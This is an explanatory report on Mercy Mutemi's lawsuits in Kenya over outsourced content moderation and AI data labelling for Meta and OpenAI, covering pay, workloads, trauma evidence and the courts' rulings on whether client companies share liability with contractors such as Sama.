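# Mercy Mutemi on AI companies' accountability for data labellers and outsourced workers

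## Who is Mercy Mutemi, and how does AI work reach Kenya through contractors?

Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who represents content moderators and data labellers in lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and against the firms that hired these workers in Nairobi. Content moderators review what people post online and remove what breaks a platform's rules. Data labellers mark text, images or video with categories so that an AI system can learn from them. In Kenya, both groups usually work for an outsourcing firm rather than the technology company that needs the work. The lawsuits depend on which of the two is legally responsible for what happens to the workers.

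Mutemi is managing partner of Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, a Kenyan law firm. According to the Ford Foundation's profile *Mercy Mutemi*, the firm works towards fair regulation of technology across Africa, and Mutemi represents both workers who build and maintain technological systems and people harmed by algorithms. Mutemi's cases also cover freedom of expression, privacy, biometric systems and financial surveillance, and Mutemi considers the most important to be a suit asking the courts to declare internet access a basic right, according to Foxglove's profile *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*. By 2024 Mutemi was running three labour cases for Facebook and TikTok moderators, as the Berlin conference re:publica (2024) noted in its speaker profile.

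Foxglove is a British nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against large technology companies. According to an overview of the litigation by the media scholar Toussaint Nothias (2026), it has supported the Kenyan law firm Nzili & Sumbi in the suits against Meta from the start. The firm files the papers, and Mutemi argues in court.

Mutemi is also executive director of The Oversight Lab, which brings strategic litigation, meaning cases chosen for their effect on the law as well as for the client. She told a Nairobi radio station that the litigation targets "structural and systemic problems" in how technology companies organise AI work in African countries (Owuor, *Mutemi*, 2026).

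### From the client company to the worker

A client company, such as Meta or OpenAI, has posts to review or examples to label. It signs a contract with a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which hires workers to do tasks for other companies. This contractor advertises the jobs, issues the employment contracts, provides the office and pays the wages. The workers log in and work through a queue of items, and the results go back to the client.

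Mutemi described some of these links in an interview with the journalist Isobel Cockerell after a September 2024 court ruling. Some of Mutemi's clients worked for Meta or OpenAI through Sama, others for Meta through Majorel, and others for Scale AI, an American supplier of training data, through Remotasks. The links to Meta also appear in court documents. The interview's only evidence for the links to OpenAI and Scale AI is Mutemi's own statement, and neither company is a party to the two moderators' petitions described below.

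Mutemi added that the contractors "are run from the U.S." and keep a registered office in Kenya. That description fits Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, better than Majorel, a Luxembourg firm according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). The registered office matters more than the headquarters because it gives a worker in Nairobi a Kenyan company to find and sue. Mutemi said that Meta, TikTok and OpenAI have no registered office in the country, and she believes they avoid having one on purpose.

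A simpler explanation for the arrangement is cost. In *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable*, Paul Barrett (2025) writes that Meta has long sent most of its moderation to contractors in places such as the Philippines, Ireland and Kenya, and that this saves the company an enormous amount of money. Barrett thinks it also encourages executives to see the work as somebody else's problem. He is not a neutral observer, since he agreed to let Mutemi submit his 2020 report on moderation to the Kenyan court. Still, his account allows for a financial motive, whereas Mutemi told Cockerell that the contractors exist "purely" to provide cover from liability.

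Workers have described their side of this contracting chain in sworn statements. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised one by Mahlet Yilma in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Yilma said she was living in Ethiopia in April 2019 when Sama advertised for Amharic-speaking call-centre agents in Nairobi. The offer letter, dated 23 April, gave the job title as "Content Moderator" without explaining it. She flew to Kenya four days later and learned only in training that the job meant applying Meta's rules to online content.

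After a month of training, moderators began reviewing a queue of items, which they call tickets. For a video, Yilma's instructions were to watch the first and last 15 seconds, decide whether it broke Meta's policies, and leave it up or take it down. The target was 60 seconds or less per ticket, and 500 to 1,000 tickets a day. The daily quota required a faster pace than the time limit did, because an eight-hour shift without a break has room for only 480 tickets at a minute each. Another Sama moderator told Hellerstein they had 60 to 70 seconds per item.

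Much of the legal argument concerns who ran that queue. As the same court recorded in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the moderators allege in their petition that Meta owned the review software, fed the tickets directly to each worker, wrote the rules and set the performance targets. The software also logged time and movements, and the petitioners say the resulting scores appeared on their payslips. Meta answered that each moderator had a written contract with Sama, and that Sama alone was the employer.

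### What the workers produce

A data labeller might be given the message "I know where you live and you will regret this." The labeller picks a category from the client's list, perhaps "threat", and perhaps a grade of severity. The message and its label make one training example. An AI system needs a great many of these examples before it can sort messages that no person has read.

Such examples can be used to train a safety classifier, a model that detects harmful text or images so that they can be blocked. A developer can run it on what users type, on a chatbot's answers before they are sent, or on the text that will train the next model. The classifier learns to recognise a category from labelled examples, so somebody has to read and label them. Mutemi's account of ChatGPT fits this use. She told Cockerell that labellers read and marked hours of text depicting sexual violence so that the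 system would recognise requests for such material and refuse them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare several answers to the same question and rate which are better. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Depending on the questions, raters may see a lot of disturbing material or none.

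Content moderation differs from both because the decision takes effect immediately on a real user's post. Mutemi thinks the difference is small. "A content moderator is essentially an AI training worker," she said on the radio in April 2026, reasoning that moderators' decisions also teach the platform's algorithm what to remove. Platforms plausibly do use past decisions this way, but both of the moderators' petitions against Meta come from people who reviewed Facebook posts, so their accounts apply to chatbot labelling only by analogy.

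### Who sued whom, and when

Daniel Motaung, a South African, joined Sama on 13 March 2019, the month the firm began moderating for Facebook in Nairobi. His petition against Sama and two Meta companies is dated 9 May 2022, according to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023). He brought the petition, *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others*, for himself and for other current and former moderators.

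According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, the suit alleges that misleading job advertisements drew people into forced labour and that bringing workers to Nairobi under false pretences amounted to human trafficking. Motaung also says that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing" and told the court that it had ended his employment lawfully. Meta said it had no contract with him.

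Eight months later, Sama announced that it was leaving the business. On 10 January 2023 its managers, including the chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, called the Facebook moderators to a meeting and told them that Meta did not want to renew its contract. By the petitioners' count, 260 moderators stood to lose their jobs. In the written notice, however, Sama said that it had decided to concentrate on labelling images and video for computer vision, and so would not be renewing with Meta. The moderators later cited this discrepancy to argue that nobody had given them a genuine reason.

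Sama first set the moderators' last working day for 28 February, then moved it to 31 March. It offered fifteen days' pay for each year of service, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of wellness support. The moderators say they could collect what they were owed only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company. Meanwhile, Meta moved the work to Majorel. Many of the moderators were foreigners whose permits depended on the job, and some were refugees.

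On 20 March 2023, 43 of them filed a second petition, against Meta, Sama and Majorel. They called the redundancy a sham, staged in retaliation for Motaung's case, and alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. The court suspended the dismissals the same day with an interim (temporary, pre-trial) order.

Others soon joined. Sources disagree on the total number of petitioners, but about 185 is the safest figure. The heading of the April 2023 ruling lists 183, with one name printed twice. The text beneath it says that 183 others joined the first 43, which would make 226. The Court of Appeal wrote in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) that 133 had joined, which would make about 176. An Associated Press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives 185, as does The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over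 moderator sackings*, while NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* gives 186.

Accounts of the size of the claim also conflict. Hellerstein reported that the moderators were suing for $1.6 billion. In their petition, the moderators seek three awards that add up to 50 million Kenyan shillings each, or 13 billion shillings for 260 people. At the exchange rate in the Associated Press report, that is roughly $90 million, before back pay, treatment costs and interest. The larger figure probably comes from *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), a separate High Court case begun in December 2022 over hateful posts in Ethiopia. That case concerns victims of online content, not workers, and Nothias reports that it includes a demand for a restitution fund of 1.6 billion.

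Meta and the moderators tried mediation in the second half of 2023, but it failed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both workers' petitions go ahead against Meta. The court decided where the claims may be heard but did not rule on their merits. Nothias described the suits as ongoing in March 2026.

The next month Sama gave notice to another 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of them on a content and data annotation contract that Meta was ending, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama had said in 2023 that it was leaving moderation to focus on annotation, but its annotation business turned out to depend on Meta too.

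### Mutemi's thesis, and who is speaking

Mutemi makes three main claims. First, a technology company that directs dangerous work should not be able to leave liability for it with the contractor that hired the workers. Second, AI products and social media platforms are safe to use because hidden workers view the material that users never see, which harms the workers' mental health. Third, Kenya bears that harm and gets little back in skills, investment or decent pay.

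She does not want the work to leave the country. "You can have dangerous work done in Kenya," she told Cockerell, as long as the workers get proper care and respect for their rights.

Versions of these claims also appear in court papers and press statements, and they do not all carry the same weight. What Mutemi says in an interview is her own opinion, and nobody cross-examines it. A petition sets out allegations that her clients will have to prove. The March 2023 petition, for instance, calls the contractors "mere conduits" that shield Meta from liability. Mutemi says much the same in person, but in the petition it is part of a legal argument that Meta has a right to answer. Her oral arguments in court also put her clients' case, as an advocate's job requires. In their affidavits, the workers swear to what they saw and did.

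Mutemi heads the Oversight Lab, which publishes under its own name and addresses its demands to governments and companies, so its wording is not necessarily hers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Lab issued a statement in November 2026 titled *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*, which calls for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

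Such statements are advocacy and need checking. When Sama announced the 2026 redundancies, the Lab condemned a process of "less than five days" as unlawful, HapaKenya (2026) reported. Sama said the layoffs would follow Kenyan labour law, according to TechCabal. By the Lab's own dates, Sama issued the notice on 16 April and told workers to leave the premises by 22 April, which is six days, or four working days excluding the weekend. Either count is far shorter than the 30 days' notice that the moderators of 2023 had told the court the law requires.

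## What does making AI and social media safe do to the workers?

Mutemi's main example of hidden AI work is the labelling of sexual violence for ChatGPT. She told Cockerell that the first version of the chatbot "had lots of sexual violence in it" and that OpenAI relied on labellers to clean it up. She described these labellers as "Kenyan youth whose mental health is now toast".

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) supports most of this account, drawing on interviews with four Sama employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work helped it remove toxic content from training data and build a tool for detecting such content, which it later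 added to ChatGPT.

Mutemi has the order of events slightly wrong. Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the labellers were cleaning up a product the public had not yet seen. The model known for often producing violent or racist remarks was ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, which had learned from text scraped from the internet.

Mutemi describes the training of a safety classifier, not RLHF, in which workers rate a chatbot's answers. She does not mention RLHF by name in the Cockerell interview, her April 2026 radio interview or her published comment on the ChatGPT labellers' petition to Parliament. OpenAI was vaguer about the difference when it replied to that petition, calling annotation one of many ways it collects human feedback to make models safer (ITWeb Africa, *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*).

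### Is a content moderator an AI training worker?

Mutemi applies the phrase "AI training worker" to Facebook's moderators too. According to Perrigo, OpenAI borrowed the idea for its detector from social media companies such as Facebook, which had already trained models on labelled examples of hate speech. A moderator who marks a post as hate speech produces much the same kind of labelled example.

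Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, swore in May 2023 that the company had separate contracts with Meta for moderation and annotation, with different qualifications, job descriptions and tools. The June 2023 ruling of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarises her affidavit. The distinction suited Sama because it was explaining why it had no other work for the moderators it was dismissing.

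Researchers with no stake in the case have also distinguished moderation from ordinary data labelling. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 people who worked in technology support or data labelling and did no moderation. Using labellers as a comparison group makes sense only if ordinary labelling is less distressing than moderation.

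Mutemi's phrase fairly describes how moderators' decisions can be used, but it is a poor guide to risk, which depends on what a worker has to look at. The labellers who read about sexual violence for OpenAI had more in common with Facebook's moderators than with colleagues who draw boxes around cars.

### Pace, disclosure and counselling

At the daily load in Mahlet Yilma's affidavit, a moderator working eight hours would have about 58 seconds per item for 500 items and about 29 seconds for 1,000. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the instruction to watch 30 seconds of each video. A moderator could reach 1,000 only if many of the items were photographs, text or very short clips.

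Alwala called the claim impossible because 1,000 items at a minute each would mean a 16-hour day. Her calculation assumes every item took the full minute, but Yilma had described 60 seconds as the upper limit. Alwala also denied any pressure to finish within that time and said Sama did not discipline people over speed or volume.

Other workers support Yilma's account of the time limit, including the moderator who spoke to Hellerstein. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo (2026) examined court papers in which former workers describe a limit of 70 seconds that later fell to 50. Yilma's affidavit is the only evidence for the figure of 1,000 items a day.

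The ChatGPT labellers had more time per item but also more to read. Three of them told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most adults take around four minutes to read 1,000 words. Sama said the requirement was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

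Workers and companies also disagree about what recruits knew. Sama says that the offer letter named the job, that training included samples of the content, and that anyone who failed a resilience test could drop out. Yilma got that chance only after she had moved from Ethiopia to Nairobi.

Company records give the workers some support on this point. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former workers request their own files under European data protection law. Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, the French group that absorbed Majorel, and two had worked for Sama. The law covers both companies because they handle data in Europe. The requests produced three employment contracts, one appointment letter and two non-disclosure agreements.

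One Teleperformance worker who moderated content had the title "Swahili customer service representative". At Sama, the words "Content Moderator" appeared in the offer letter and a contract extension but not in the main contract. The only description of duties that Sama supplied referred to helping "our community" and did not mention traumatic material or any risk to mental health. The non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and stayed in force for five years after the job ended.

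Five files are too few to show how common any of this was, and Tighanimine and colleagues do not claim they do. Five of the seven researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union, which campaigns on these issues. But the documents came from the employers, so on job titles and missing warnings they are better evidence than anyone's memory.

Once the work began, Sama offered counselling. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who reviewed videos of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, said under oath that she once stood up and screamed during a live video of a killing. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor, but she said the counsellor "could not reverse what I saw". She said that in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, counsellors mostly nodded and listened, and she objected that they were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists.

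Sama replied that its counsellors were professionally accredited in Kenya, saw each moderator every two weeks, were available around the clock and could refer people to specialists. It said its insurance covered mental health treatment up to 1 million shillings for inpatients and 50,000 for outpatients. This doesn't really answer Gebrekidan, because an accredited counsellor is not a psychiatrist and 50,000 shillings, under $400, does not buy much outpatient therapy. The court provisionally ordered psychiatric care in place of the counselling.

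The accounts from the ChatGPT project also conflict. All four employees told Perrigo that counselling was rare and unhelpful, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama said that both individual and group sessions were available. OpenAI, which left pay and mental health care to Sama, said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, that there would be a limit on explicit content and that anyone could opt out without penalty. The labellers' later petition claimed that they received no psychosocial support at all.

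### What the work pays

The widely repeated figure of "less than $2 an hour" comes from the same investigation. Perrigo calculated that junior labellers, who made up most of the three teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and that the senior staff who checked their work took home up to $2. Junior staff received a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month, about $170, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus made up close to a third of their regular pay.

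Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs earned the top rate. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, so the difference between that rate and the workers' pay is not all profit.

In February 2022, Sama ended the contracts early. It said that OpenAI had asked for some illegal categories of images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff such content, the labellers answered that the job was how they provided for their families. Their answer somewhat supports Mutemi's view that the work should become safer rather than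 leave Kenya.

Facebook moderators seem to have earned more, though the figures conflict. Odongo reports both 21,000 shillings a month and about 283 shillings ($2.20) an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in other countries. The two Kenyan figures cannot describe the same full-time job, because 283 shillings an hour for 45 hours a week comes to about 55,000 a month. The hourly rate is closer to the pay in Sama's files, which show a salary of 40,000 shillings plus a 20,000 allowance.

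More recent pay is no better for labellers. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, reported that Sama had raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. That is above the legal minimum wage but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama left dependants out of its calculation of food costs. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a Sama labeller who lost her job in April 2026 said she earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax after more than ten years at the company, roughly $1.30 an hour for eight-hour shifts five days a week.

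### Evidence of injury

The main medical evidence comes from the moderators' lawsuit. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 volunteers from among the 185 claimants. Kanyanya classed 81% of them, about 117 people, as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Mutemi's firm filed the reports in court on 4 December 2024.

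PTSD symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and lasting changes in mood and thinking. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators in other studies have reported these symptoms too. Odongo writes that at least 40 people in the Kenyan group were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Four had developed a fear of patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies.

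Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work and found many still in a "precarious emotional state", according to an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Distress that lasts a year is unlikely to be a passing reaction. A high share of the claimants also volunteered to be examined. Even if all 41 who did not were well, 63% of the whole group would still have severe PTSD.

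It is harder to say how much of this the job caused. Kanyanya named moderation as the main cause, but the people examined were suing for damages, so they had a financial interest in the result. Some of the moderators were refugees from war, and others had watched a war in their own country unfold on screen. All of them had lost their jobs, and many risked losing the right to stay in Kenya. Any of these experiences can damage mental health. A fair test would compare the moderators with people of similar background who had done other work, but there was no comparison group.

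Campaigners have overstated the test results. Martha Dark of Foxglove told Stockwell that moderation had traumatised "100 percent of hundreds" of those tested, but Kanyanya had tested 144. Sama swore in 2023 that any illness the moderators had did not come from their employment. Meta declined to discuss the medical reports, but said that its contracts set expectations on counselling, training and pay, and that moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white.

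A medical record from October 2021, before the lawsuit, shows that a consultant psychiatrist diagnosed Yilma with insomnia, linked it to irregular sleeping hours and recommended day shifts. At least part of the harm may therefore have come from her shift schedule rather than the videos. Yilma says she had already asked for day shifts in 2019 and got one week of them; Sama says she asked for only one week.

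An anonymous survey of a whole workforce would avoid the problem of examining people for a lawsuit. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports such a survey at an international moderation company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Fairwork sought approval for a company-wide survey at Sama in 2024 but did not get it. Sama had stopped moderating content by then, so the survey would have covered labellers.

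There is much less evidence about labellers, and most of it is testimony. The four employees on the ChatGPT project said the work had scarred them mentally, and the petition to Parliament lists PTSD, depression, anxiety and insomnia without clinical figures. Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026) that he developed insomnia and PTSD after months of labelling pornography frame by frame and then, in a second job, writing the messages of supposed AI sex chatbots. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions.

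Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda, but did not intend the sample to be representative. It gave the company 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. The score does not measure illness, and Sama earned the point for safe working conditions after it revised its policies. The workers complained mostly about targets, surveillance and short contracts. Some had attended wellness sessions outside paid hours, which Sama then agreed to count as working time. One image annotator said that after a shift her brain felt "locked in a tiny container", which is a real strain but a different injury from the one Kanyanya diagnosed.

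### How much AI still depends on this work

AI companies still buy a great deal of human labelling. Arends cites a March 2026 count by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, which found almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 of these intermediaries. Until April, Sama's staff in Nairobi were labelling data for Meta's AI products, including its smart glasses.

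Most of this reporting concerns labelling in general, so it does not show how many people still read violent or sexual text to make chatbots safe. *Locating Risk* (2025) suggests that such work may be a growing share of what remains, because software is taking over routine annotation and people increasingly get the complex and disturbing material. Newer jobs such as red-teaming involve similar exposure. Red-teamers repeatedly try to make a model produce harmful output and record the results, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares the strain on them to that on moderators.

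Developers can replace some human raters by having one AI model judge another's answers. Neither Arends nor Koebler measures how widely developers have done this. Even where this works well and fewer people have to read such material in future, it does not help those who have already read it.

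## Can a technology company leave liability with its contractor?

Mutemi argues that if workers prove in court that this work injured them, the client company should be among those who pay for treatment and damages. In her view, contractors such as Sama are only agents, because the client decides what the work is. The client has no registered office in Kenya, so a worker with a complaint finds only the contractor. Recruiters also leave out the client's name, so some people accept a job without knowing which company the work is for. Mutemi told Cockerell that the arrangement gives technology companies "cover of escaping liability".

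Her clients' court papers support the point about recruitment. According to the summary of their case by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, the offer letters did not mention Facebook, and recruits learned the client's name only in training. Mahlet Yilma recalled an interviewer asking what she found offensive on social media, though she thought she was applying for a call-centre job. A company might want this secrecy to avoid liability, or simply because it treats its supplier contracts as confidential.

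Only the claim about agency matters much in law. Meta's reasons for having no office in Nairobi are irrelevant if it directed the moderators' work, and a vague job advertisement would not make it their employer if it didn't. Mutemi argued more narrowly in court than she does in interviews, telling the Court of Appeal that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when the work harms someone. She cited a 2005 judgment of the same court. She also argued that a company can violate the constitutional rights of people it controls even if it has no contract with them.

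### Meta's defence

Meta relies first on the moderators' written contracts with Sama, which accepts that it was their employer. Meta says it bought a service and had no part in recruiting or dismissing anyone. Its lawyers argued that it could not extend contracts it had never signed or issue work permits, which only the immigration department can do.

Kenyan law gives this defence some support. In a 2022 case about workers supplied to the logistics company Bolloré, the labour court held that the contractor was their sole employer, because both the outsourcing agreement and the workers' own evidence supported that conclusion. Close supervision by a client also does not prove that the client is the employer. A bank that outsources its call centre usually supplies the script and software and measures the length of calls, but few people would say that it employs the call centre's staff.

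In an affidavit for Sama, Alwala swore that Meta's contract was with Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to the Nairobi firm, so the Nairobi firm and Meta had "no direct legal relationship". But according to the labour court's summary, the same affidavit described the separate moderation and annotation contracts as agreements between the Nairobi firm and Meta. At least one of these descriptions is wrong or loosely worded.

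Meta also argued that Kenya's constitution does not bind its two companies, which are based in California and Dublin and, they say, do not trade in Kenya. Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian judgment that an American company with many online customers in Australia was doing business there. Meta's argument also seems weaker for this claim than for most, because the moderators say they were harmed at their desks in Nairobi.

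### The labour court's ruling of June 2023

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya sided with the moderators on almost every point. Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who has entered into a contract of service to employ a person, and the definition includes that employer's agent, foreman or manager. Ongaya drew on a 2006 English case for the view that the essentials of employment are a duty to provide paid work, a duty to do it, and control, whether or not the money passes through somebody else.

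The evidence of control came mainly from the workers. Yilma swore that Meta determined the training materials, software, standards, number of moderators, and their pay and psychological support. Sama admitted that the moderators followed Meta's rules and could do the work only in Meta's system, called SRT. Ongaya also accepted the moderators' account of how SRT assigned, timed and scored their work.

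The judge concluded that Meta was the principal employer because it owned both the "digital work" and the "digital workspace". Sama, as Meta's agent, recruited and trained people, provided the office and handled personnel matters. Sama was also an employer, so the ruling meant that the moderators could hold both companies responsible.

Ongaya's reasoning has weak points. Sama had admitted that the moderators used Meta's software but said its own managers tracked their work, and Ongaya gave little reason for preferring the moderators' version. He also quoted an earlier Kenyan judgment which held that control is no longer conclusive and that the documents and the method of payment are critical. Here both point towards Sama, whose head of personnel signed the one contract extension Ongaya examined. He answered that the original offer email did not identify any employer.

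Ongaya was also deciding on an incomplete record. He struck out Meta's only affidavit because it was dated a month after it was filed, although he noted that it mostly made legal points that Meta's lawyers had also argued. More importantly, nobody had shown him the outsourcing contract. He accepted that Meta was entitled to outsource moderation, but said it had to show how the contract divided an employer's duties. Without that evidence, he held, the duties fell on Meta. His finding therefore depended partly on the companies' failure to disclose the contract, which could help either side if it is produced at trial.

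Ongaya found a second basis for liability in the Occupational Safety and Health Act 2007, which places duties on whoever occupies a workplace. He treated SRT, Meta's moderation software, as a workplace and Meta as its owner and occupier. This could help Mutemi even if Meta is not the employer, because a duty to keep a workplace safe can exist without an employment contract. But the Act was written for physical premises. It defines an owner as the person who receives the rent or profits from them, which is an awkward description of Meta's role. Ongaya acknowledged that the medical examination rules made under the Act did not cover digital work, and he asked five other parties to the case to review the law and report back.

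Because the judge considered the work inherently hazardous, he ordered Meta and Sama to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" in place of wellness counselling. He had little evidence of illness at that point. He relied on Yilma's insomnia diagnosis and treated the fact that Sama provided counsellors as an admission that the job was dangerous. Treating counselling as an admission seems unfair, since it would penalise an employer for taking precautions.

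Ongaya also blocked the redundancies, extended the moderators' contracts and told the companies to put foreign workers' immigration status in order. To get these interim orders, the moderators had to show an apparently good case and a risk of harm that money could not repair. They did not have to prove their allegations at that stage, and the companies had not yet had the chance to cross-examine the moderators.

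### What survived the appeals

Meta had meanwhile been trying to get out of both lawsuits by disputing jurisdiction, the court's power to hear a case against it. In February 2023 the labour court found that Motaung should have obtained permission before serving court papers on Meta abroad, but it let him correct the mistake and kept Meta in the case. In April it also rejected Meta's objections to the second petition. That July the Court of Appeal refused to pause the two cases while Meta appealed, according to Citizen Digital's *Court of Appeal quashes Meta's bid to stop suit by content moderators*.

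Ongaya had encouraged the parties to settle, but Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports that talks collapsed in October 2023. By then the two sides were also disputing wages. Muthoni's (2024) *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* reports that Mutemi told the labour court Sama had stopped paying her clients in breach of the court's orders, while Sama said it was paying those whose contracts had not expired. Meta's lawyer, Fred Ojiambo, objected that Meta could not be made to pay people it had no contract with.

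The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt and to make Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, pay 10 million shillings a day. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi refused in December 2023. He found that the steps Meta had taken during the case were lawful and did not amount to contempt, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023). Martha Dark of Foxglove responded that the June ruling was still the most important and that Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers", as quoted in DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*.

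That ruling stood for another nine months, until the Court of Appeal overturned it on 20 September 2024. The court delivered two judgments that day, and *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) received less attention. In it, three judges dismissed the moderators' application and set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", together with every order that followed from it. This removed both the principal-employer finding and the care order.

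Ongaya had discussed who the employer was in his reasons but not in his formal orders, and Mutemi argued that this finding could not be appealed because a party can appeal only against orders. The judges replied that this made no difference, because he had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence, which risked prejudicing the trial. They objected to the care order on similar grounds, since whether the moderators were ill, and why, were among the main questions for trial. The companies said that the only medical report before the court was about insomnia. Ian Kanyanya's PTSD assessments reached the court more than two months later.

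The judges left the trial court to decide whether Sama was the only employer and whether the moderators were well. Mutemi's position is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, but her argument about control can still succeed. The 2023 ruling did not settle Kenyan law on outsourcing.

In the other judgment that day, the same three judges ruled for the moderators and dismissed Meta's appeals over jurisdiction. Kombo (2024), in *Facebook Faces Legal Battle in Kenya*, quotes Mutemi welcoming the decision. The ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. Meta had asked to be removed from the cases but had filed no sworn evidence for its factual claims. The judges held that a trial is needed to decide whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators and whether the alleged violations happened there, because these facts are disputed. Meta therefore has to defend itself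 in Kenya, where it can still argue that it does no business in the country.

### Cases still undecided

More than four years after Motaung filed his petition, no court is known to have decided, after a full trial, who employed Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. In November 2026, Ngugi still described accountability for their mental health as disputed.

Thirty other former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, identified only as MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not conform. Shared equally, the claim comes to 120 million shillings (more than $900,000) each, over twice the 50 million for each moderator in the 2023 petition. It is unclear who represents the thirty, so the claim should not be counted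 among Mutemi's cases. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* describes more than 100 former workers seeking accountability for exploitative conditions, some of whom may be existing petitioners.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case with more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States who were hired by contractors, without admitting wrongdoing. That is about $5,000 each before legal fees, whereas each petitioner in the 2023 Kenyan case is asking for roughly $350,000. The settlement shows that a client company can compensate a contractor's workers without becoming their employer. It does little to answer the legal question, because the case ended before a court decided whether Facebook was liable.

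A more recent case in Spain closely resembles the Kenyan one. The Canadian contractor Telus dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The union FIST has sued both companies and asked a court to cancel the redundancies, which it says were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. More than half of those dismissed had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Telus had agreed the redundancy package with the main unions, whereas the Kenyan moderators say Sama never consulted them.

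### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024

Kenya's parliament could change the rules before the courts reach a decision. According to *Legal Alert*, a summary by the law firm Spencer West, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 would require outsourcing firms to give their workers the resources they need and to answer for any claim the workers bring about their employment. An outsourcing firm could not defend itself by saying that somebody else benefited from the work.

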